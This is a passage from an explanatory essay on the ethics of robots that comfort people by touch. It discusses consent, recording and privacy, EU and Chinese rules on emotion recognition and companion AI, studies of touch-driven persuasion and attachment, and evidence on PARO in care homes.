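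A better design would have the robot keep its fingers open and withdraw its hand after perhaps ten seconds unless the man did something to keep it there, such as tightening his grip. Some people would dislike this, as HuggieBot's users disliked hugs that ended too soon, and a grieving man might feel rejected. But he could reach out again, whereas a man who has frozen may be unable to pull away or object.

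### Does asking spoil the comfort?

Friends rarely ask permission before putting an arm around someone who is crying. Asking makes the person admit that they need comfort, and an unrequested hug is kind partly because somebody noticed.

Friends can skip the question because they have learned over the years who likes hugs, and they usually check anyway by half raising an arm and waiting a moment. A robot that met the man in the corridor a minute ago doesn't know whether he likes hugs, and the experiment with Pepper suggests that people may not understand its half-raised arm. Less is also lost when a robot asks than when a friend does, because no person has noticed his tears.

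There is also a little evidence that asking aloud does no harm. Gujran and Jung found no significant difference in how students rated Pepper with and without the spoken invitations. But each group had 25 students, none of them in distress, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

A hospital could also ask patients on admission, when most of them are calmer, whether a robot may offer them its hand if they are upset. A patient could set conditions, such as "only when I'm alone". The robot would then not need to ask while the patient is upset. It would still have to hold out its hand and wait for the patient to take it, because someone who agreed on admission may later want to be left alone.

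### People who can't ask

A more serious objection is that the people who most need comfort may be unable to invite it. A woman with advanced dementia who cries at night may not understand a robot that asks whether she wants comfort, and a man who has lost his speech after a stroke may understand the question but be unable to answer. Robots that comfort only people who invite it could therefore leave out patients who can't understand or answer.

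Part of the answer is to let people invite a robot's touch without words. Staff could leave PARO, the robot seal, within the woman's reach and give the man a button to press.

Someone who can't consent can still show whether she likes something. A carer who knows the woman could try the robot's hand with her during the day, stay to watch, and stop if she stiffened or turned away. Her family could say whether she ever liked strangers touching her.

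When a resident is crying, it is safer for the robot to presume that she would want a person to come than that she consents to being touched, so it should call the night nurse. Sarathy and colleagues say that anyone who acts on presumed consent has to justify the contact, for instance by showing that it was minor and customary. A light touch on the hand is minor, but it isn't customary from a robot, and crying is rarely an emergency that leaves no time to fetch somebody.

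On nights when the nurse is busy, a woman who would have liked a hand to hold won't get one. Supporters of the middle position have to accept this or relax the rule for people whose carers know their reactions well. Relaxing it seems better than denying people comfort because they can't speak.

### What the robot records

Someone who accepts a robot's hand has agreed to be touched, but probably not to be recorded. Yet the robot has to sense a refusal to respect it. It needs a camera to see a shaken head, a microphone to hear "stop" and touch sensors to detect someone pulling away. The middle position therefore requires some of the surveillance that worries critics.

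Sensing does much less harm if the robot discards the data immediately, but companies have reasons to keep it. Coggins imagines a home companion robot that might overhear a couple discussing their finances or film someone undressing. It would probably send recordings to its manufacturer to improve the product, and technology companies often employ people to watch such footage. The manufacturer might sell the data, or hackers might steal it.

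Comfort can also lead people to disclose information, as Pepper's hand-holding did in the simulated counselling study, though only when the robot had a human-like voice. A robot that comforts people well may therefore collect more sensitive data than one that doesn't.

Children are particularly easy to mislead about who is listening. A child who whispers a secret to Huggable, the robotic teddy bear, can't be expected to guess that its operator is listening through a smartphone inside it. Berzuk and colleagues point out that parents who think their child needs a robot may have to accept whatever terms the company offers. In a shared hospital room, the robot's camera may film the patient in the next bed, who hasn't agreed to any terms.

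Hospitals and care homes should ask for consent to touch and to recording separately, while the person is calm, and should offer the same comfort to people who refuse to let the robot store anything.

### What EU law requires

A robot may also record what it infers about someone's feelings. EmoPus, the octopus-shaped prototype, has a vision sensor, a small radar and software that infers emotion from the user's voice. Howcroft and colleagues note that its makers didn't specify which emotions the software recognises.

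The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for such software. It defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces, voices or movements. The definition excludes software that infers sadness from a person's words alone, and software that detects pain, which the Act treats as a physical state. It may also exclude a robot that detects tears and holds out a tissue, if the robot draws no conclusion about how the person feels.

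Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that looked for sad pupils to comfort would therefore probably be illegal in an EU school. A care home is also a workplace, so a robot that reads residents' emotions from their faces can't legally do the same to staff.

In most other settings, the Act allows emotion recognition on certain conditions. Whoever uses the system, such as a hospital, must tell people that it is operating by the time they first encounter it. The article containing this duty took effect on 2 August 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*. An amending law postponed other parts of the Act shortly beforehand, but *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that these duties to inform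 people were not postponed.

The postponed duties are more demanding. The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, so manufacturers will have to manage the risks, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it works for the groups it is meant for, such as older people. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, attributes the delay mainly to technical standards that weren't ready.

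The AI Act requires hospitals to tell people about emotion recognition, but not to get their consent. Whether they need consent depends on EU data protection law, which restricts the use of health data but allows it with explicit consent or for providing health or social care. A hospital may therefore not need the patient's agreement. A notice at the entrance to the ward might meet the legal duty to inform people, but it would do little for someone too upset to read it.

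## Influence, attachment and the place of human carers

A touch that puts people at ease may also make them more willing to do what someone asks. In the 1980s, psychologists found that waitresses who briefly touched customers on the hand or shoulder when returning their change got bigger tips. They called this the Midas touch. In later studies, touch led customers to shop for longer, buy more on impulse and drink more alcohol. A comforting robot could have the same effect, even if its designer meant it only to be kind.

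### Saying yes to a robot

Laura Hoffmann and Nicole Krämer, who review that research in *The persuasive power of robot touch*, had 48 students talk to the robot NAO, which played a student counsellor. A hidden operator ran the robot from a script. Each student rested a hand on a box that supposedly measured skin conductance but was really there to keep the hand within the robot's reach.

NAO patted half the students on the hand at four points in the conversation. With the others it made the same movement slightly higher, without touching them. During the third pat it mentioned a popular Business English course that would look good on a CV, and asked whether the student was interested.

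Of the students who gave a clear answer, 17 of 21 (81%) in the touched group said yes, compared with 10 of 21 (48%) in the other group. With groups this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 61 percentage points. Hoffmann and Krämer's test gave a 2% probability of so large a gap arising by chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about 5%, right at the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Saying yes also did not commit the students to anything, since the robot only asked whether they were interested.

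Students the robot patted felt better during the conversation than those it didn't (4.1 against 3.7 on a five-point scale), but they didn't like the robot more or feel closer to it. Both groups rated their closeness to it at about 2 out of 7. If the pat changed their answers, it did so without changing their opinion of the robot. Asking residents what they think of a robot therefore can't tell a care home whether it is influencing them.

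Other attempts to influence people through a robot's touch have mostly failed. NAO's hand on the shoulder during a horror film didn't make people give more to the Red Cross. When the experimenter dropped some papers after the counselling session, 13 of the 23 students the robot had touched helped pick them up, compared with 9 of the 23 it hadn't touched, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hoffmann and Krämer point out that in studies of human touch, the person who needs help usually does the touching. They also describe an experiment in which people received unfair offers of money while a small robot touched their arm. Their brains reacted less strongly to the unfairness, but their behaviour didn't change.

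### Taking more risks

Ren and Belpaeme (2024), in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour*, studied something closer to bad advice. They had 38 adults play a computer game, a standard laboratory measure of risk-taking, in which they pumped up 30 balloons one at a time. Each pump earned a cent, and players could bank the money at any time. Each balloon burst at an unpredictable point, and players who hadn't banked by then lost what it had earned. In this version, the money wasn't real.

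Everyone played four rounds in varying order. They played one alone and one beside NAO, which urged them to keep pumping when they wanted to stop early. In another, NAO also invited them to shake its hand, give it a high five or touch its head. In the remaining round, they held it on their lap.

The usual score is the average number of pumps on balloons that didn't burst. Players averaged 55 alone and 56 when the robot only talked, so its encouragement alone had almost no effect. They averaged 62 with the gentle touches and 61 with the robot on their lap. The gain from touch is about half a standard deviation, a medium effect. Touch didn't increase players' earnings, because they also burst more balloons. They earned €9.31 with gentle touch and €9.53 when the robot only talked, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

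The gentle touches also lowered a measure of stress based on heartbeats, from 0.66 with the talking robot to 0.47. But calm may not explain the extra risk-taking, because players who held the robot on their lap took just as many risks without becoming less stressed. Ninety per cent of them said it felt like holding a baby, which may be why they didn't relax. So a robot's touch might make people less cautious even if it fails to comfort them.

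To test whether touching any object would have the same effect as touching the robot, Ren and Belpaeme had 36 other people play the game beside a plastic box with the same texture as NAO. On-screen messages asked them to touch the box. Players averaged 60 pumps with encouraging messages, 59 with neutral ones and 57 when they didn't touch the box. The differences weren't significant, and Ren and Belpaeme conclude that the robot's influence is social and not just physical.

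That may be right, but the box is weak evidence for it. Touching the box raised scores by two or three pumps and touching the robot raised them by five or six, but the researchers didn't test whether the two increases differed. The box also lacked NAO's voice, face and moving arms. A better control would keep the talking robot in the room and have it ask people to tap the box.

### When the robot has something to sell

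If touch does get more people to say yes, a company could profit from an effect far smaller than the one in the counselling experiment. If touch persuaded one extra customer in fifty to subscribe, no customer would notice any pressure, and a study of 48 people would have almost no chance of detecting the effect. But the company could easily detect it by comparing sales from thousands of robots.

A comforting robot is also used when people are least likely to think an offer through. A woman whose husband has just died may be holding the robot's hand when it mentions a plan with longer visits. A human salesman who did this would know he was taking advantage of her, and shame might stop him. The simplest protection is to bar a robot that has touched someone to comfort them from selling or recommending anything that benefits its maker until at least the next day.

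Requests that are in the person's own interest are harder to judge. Hoffmann and Krämer suggest that robots could use touch to encourage people to exercise or take their medication, and nurses already put a hand on a patient's arm while coaxing him to swallow a tablet. But a patient who refuses a tablet sometimes has a good reason, such as side effects he hasn't mentioned. A nurse can ask him about it, and a doctor can change the prescription. If a robot's touch persuades him to take the tablet, nobody learns why he was refusing it. It would be safer for a member of staff to discuss the tablet with him, without involving the robot.

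### Attachment after fifteen minutes

Touch may also affect how people feel about the robot, although it didn't in the experiment with the Business English course. Howcroft and colleagues review a study in which Zhang and colleagues ran simulated counselling sessions with Pepper. Thirty students in China talked with the robot for 10 to 15 minutes about the stress of work and study, while an operator triggered its scripted lines. In some conversations Pepper lowered its hand onto the student's, and it spoke in either a human-like or a mechanical voice.

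Students felt more attached to Pepper when it held their hand, whether its voice was mechanical or human-like. The increase was larger with the mechanical voice, but attachment was highest when Pepper held their hand and spoke in the human-like voice. Zhang and colleagues calculated that about two-fifths of the increase came from students seeing the robot as more empathic.

The greater willingness to confide appeared only with the human-like voice, and it was based on what students said they would disclose, which isn't the same as what they would actually tell a robot. *Robot reciprocation of hugs increases both interacting times and self-disclosures* (Shiomi, Nakata and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence about behaviour. Its 48 participants stayed longer with a robot and told it more about themselves if it returned their hugs.

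"Attachment" is a strong word for what students reported after fifteen minutes with a robot in a laboratory. They may simply have enjoyed the conversation. But the suggested improvements to Pepper would probably increase the feeling. Its hand was cold and rigid, and Zhang and colleagues think that warming or softening it might strengthen attachment.

An older experiment, which Hoffmann and Krämer summarise, suggests that warmth has mixed effects. People watched a horror film with a small toy-like robot, and some of them held its hand. Those who held a heated hand felt more friendship with the robot than people who didn't touch it, but also more fear of it. They trusted it more than people who held a cold hand. Designers who add heating to make a robot's touch more soothing may therefore also increase people's trust in the robot, whether or not that trust is justified.

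### Softness and the instinct to bond

Arnold and Scheutz, in *The Tactile Ethics of Soft Robotics* (2017), argue that designers should worry about this before they build the robot. Engineers like soft bodies because they are safer, and people prefer them. Arnold and Scheutz accept both points but think softness also draws on the way people form their first attachments. Like other higher mammals, people form these through touch, and carers and infants learn to respond to each other that way.

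People already bond with machines that feel nothing for them, even ones that aren't soft or designed for affection. Soldiers have held funerals for bomb-detecting robots, and some owners have bought presents for their robot vacuum cleaners. Arnold and Scheutz expect a soft robot to bring people physically closer, make them more trusting and lead them to imagine that it has feelings.

They also doubt that software can undo this, for example by having the robot remind people that it is a machine or discourage them from treating it as a friend. The feel of its body may influence people more than its words do, and without their noticing. People could form quite different relationships with a hard robot and a soft one, even if both ran the same program.

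Arnold and Scheutz think designers should allow people to become attached to a robot as they do to a good tool, which they know well and would miss but don't think of as caring about them. They recommend that a robot show it has registered a touch without suggesting that the touch pleased or hurt it. When the robot touches someone, the purpose should be clear. It might also need lights, sounds or movements to remind people that it isn't alive.

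The argument is plausible, but Arnold and Scheutz offer no experiment in which people live with hard and soft versions of the same robot. Their advice would also rule out much of what makes PARO, the best-known comforting robot, work. PARO behaves as if it likes being stroked, and it would be closer to an ordinary stuffed toy if it only flashed a light to show that it had registered contact.

The advice makes more sense for a robot that talks, gives advice or sells things. If someone imagines that PARO is pleased, her mistake is hard to exploit because the robot seal makes no requests. But if she imagines that a humanoid robot is pleased and would be hurt if she cancelled its subscription, she could lose money by keeping it.

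Arnold and Scheutz also worry about the habits people might learn from soft robots. Cute things can provoke aggression as well as tenderness, and people might treat a robot roughly if squeezing it neither hurts them nor breaks it. A child who learns to punch a padded robot when he is angry could carry the habit elsewhere. They concede that a soft robot might instead seem more vulnerable than a hard one, so people might treat it more gently.

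### What happens over months

Attachment matters more if it lasts, but few researchers have followed people long enough to find out whether it does. *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner* (Xiang and Kikuchi, 2026) reviews two studies of Hyodol, a doll-like companion robot for older people in South Korea. In one, the robot's benefits were apparent after three months but had disappeared by six. In the other, people who had kept a Hyodol for an average of 18 months said it had become part of their daily routine. Some who had little other support described it as a substitute for family.

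The two studies used different methods, so they don't show that any one person's benefits faded while her bond remained. If that did happen, she would be dependent on a machine that no longer made her feel better, and unlikely to give it up.

Most recent studies lasting several weeks involve robots that talk to people and never touch them. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, unpaid carers for friends or relatives talked to a robot online. They confided in it more as the weeks went on, found it increasingly comforting and felt less lonely and less stressed. So a robot can gain people's confidence without touching them. It is unknown whether touch would have sped this up or made it harder for the carers to stop confiding in the robot.

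Xiang and Kikuchi ran a six-week experiment in which 18 older Japanese adults had a weekly conversation with either a person or RoBoHoN, a small humanoid robot. They also varied the kind of encouragement, which left only four or five people in each group. The results hint that people and robots might both be useful, but the groups were much too small to show which is better.

A larger study they cite, of 296 first-year university students, is more informative. Over two weeks, chatting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than chatting with another student did. Lonely students who use a chatbot because nobody else is available may still benefit, but those who use it instead of meeting people would probably be worse off.

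### Whether robots replace carers

Critics of comforting robots fear that care homes will use them to cut the time staff spend with residents. Defenders say the robots give staff and residents something to do together, or free staff from other work so they have more time to talk. The closest thing to a test of these claims is care homes' years of experience with PARO.

On the whole, the studies of PARO support the defenders. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO*, a 2019 review, describes the robotic seal as an ice-breaker between residents and staff. In one study, introducing PARO seemed to make staff more willing to talk to and work with residents who had dementia, especially moderate dementia. In an American study, residents' activity kept increasing for seven weeks, longer than one would expect from novelty alone.

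But PARO itself may not be what brings people together. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* summarises an 18-month comparison of PARO with a stuffed lion among 30 residents of a home for older people, most of whom had mild or moderate dementia. Residents talked more to PARO than to the lion and showed more positive feeling, but interaction with staff increased in both groups. That increase may have come from a member of staff coming over, sitting down and handing the resident something soft to hold.

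Reviewers disagree about whether the seal makes residents' lives better overall. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a 2023 review, counts three studies in which PARO improved or stabilised quality of life, with effects that seemed to develop over 7 to 10 weeks. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, from 2019, pooled four studies and found no evidence that robot pets improved quality of life more than usual care did (pooled difference −0.21 standard deviations, interval −0.61 to 0.21). Pooling is the better method because a list of positive studies can leave out the disappointing ones. The 2019 review did find that residents engaged more with people or activities in three of the four studies that measured engagement.

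More recent research covers the work PARO creates for staff. Ohno, Zeid and Hung (2025), in *A Seal That Heals*, followed ten residents in a Canadian care home who met PARO in group sessions over four weeks, and showed video clips of the sessions to ten staff. The residents were delighted with the seal. In a similar study from 2026, *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)*, staff thought the robot would be worth having if it fitted into their working day and worked better than what they already had. These conditions are reasonable, and they imply that staff have to spend time on PARO before it saves them any.

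The evidence from PARO is of limited use for judging a humanoid that comforts people by itself, because somebody has to fetch the seal, put it on a resident's lap, supervise her and clean it afterwards. The robot adds to human contact partly because it can't work without people. A humanoid that noticed a crying resident, went to her room and held her hand would need nobody there, which is why a short-staffed home might buy it. The argument that robots will relieve staff shortages depends on this independence, but the evidence that they don't displace carers comes from PARO, which can do very little without staff.

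Watching the sessions would also not reveal the kind of replacement that critics fear. A manager who has a comforting robot may not fill the next vacancy, or a daughter may visit every other Sunday because her mother seems happier. To detect this, researchers would have to give robots to some homes and not to others, then record for a year how many minutes a day each resident spends with staff and visitors. None of the PARO studies described here did this. The closest is the study of Japanese homes in which those that adopted robots employed more staff, but the robots there were mostly for lifting and monitoring.

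A care home could guard against a robot replacing its carers by keeping staffing levels fixed when it buys one, and by having the robot call a carer whenever it comforts a resident. Even if the carer arrived twenty minutes later, she would know that the resident had been crying.

### Companions for sale, and China's rules

Companies that sell home robots have different reasons from care homes for wanting people to become attached to the robots. A firm that sells a robot once gains little if the owner is still fond of it three years later, but one that charges a monthly fee for the software loses income when the owner loses interest. A company that promises a humanoid "will love you unconditionally" is selling the relationship itself.

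Such promises appeal most to the people psychologists worry about, children and older adults. Wang Zhechen of Fudan University told Xinhua (*China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026) that both groups are more prone to emotional attachment to AI because it is always available, endlessly patient and always compliant. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. The survey covered AI in general, mostly software on a screen. A humanoid with silicone skin would add touch to that availability, patience and compliance.

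China has responded to the risk of emotional dependence with interim measures on humanlike interactive AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship or emotional care, but not to customer service, work assistants or teaching tools without such interaction. According to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, providers may not aim to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them addicted.

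The practices banned in 郭's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) include flattering users so much that it damages their real relationships, and using emotional manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions. The second ban would presumably cover a robot that strokes a widow's hand while selling her a subscription. The rules are stricter for children. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that minors may not be offered either service. A toy bear that a real grandfather talks through should still be legal, since he isn't virtual, but one that imitates a dead grandfather is probably illegal.

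The measures cover interaction through text, images, audio, video and similar forms, but don't mention touch. They probably cover a companion robot that talks, but it is less clear whether they cover one that only hugs people or purrs.

Some of the safeguards also suit a phone better than a robot. Providers must remind users after two hours of continuous use, and show a pop-up or something equally noticeable when someone seems dependent. A robot may have no screen for a pop-up, and comforting touches last seconds or minutes, so someone could rely on them every night for years without triggering the two-hour reminder. The reminder could also miss dependence on a talking machine. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years, asking about the weather and what to wear. That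 sounds harmless, but if she became dependent on the speaker, a two-hour limit wouldn't catch it.

Providers in China also have to detect distress and step in during a crisis, so they must monitor people's feelings closely. EU law treats much of that monitoring as high-risk when it relies on faces or voices. A robot maker that sells in both places will have to watch its customers in China for signs of dependence and justify doing the same in Europe.

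The same Chinese measures also encourage companies to develop companionship services for older people, who are among those Wang thinks most likely to become attached. Chen Liang, a law professor quoted by 郭, expects the rules to push companies away from trying to keep users hooked and towards healthier services with clear limits. A company that makes robots that touch people could show that it had made this change by recording whether its customers see other people less often after a year with the robot, and publishing the results.
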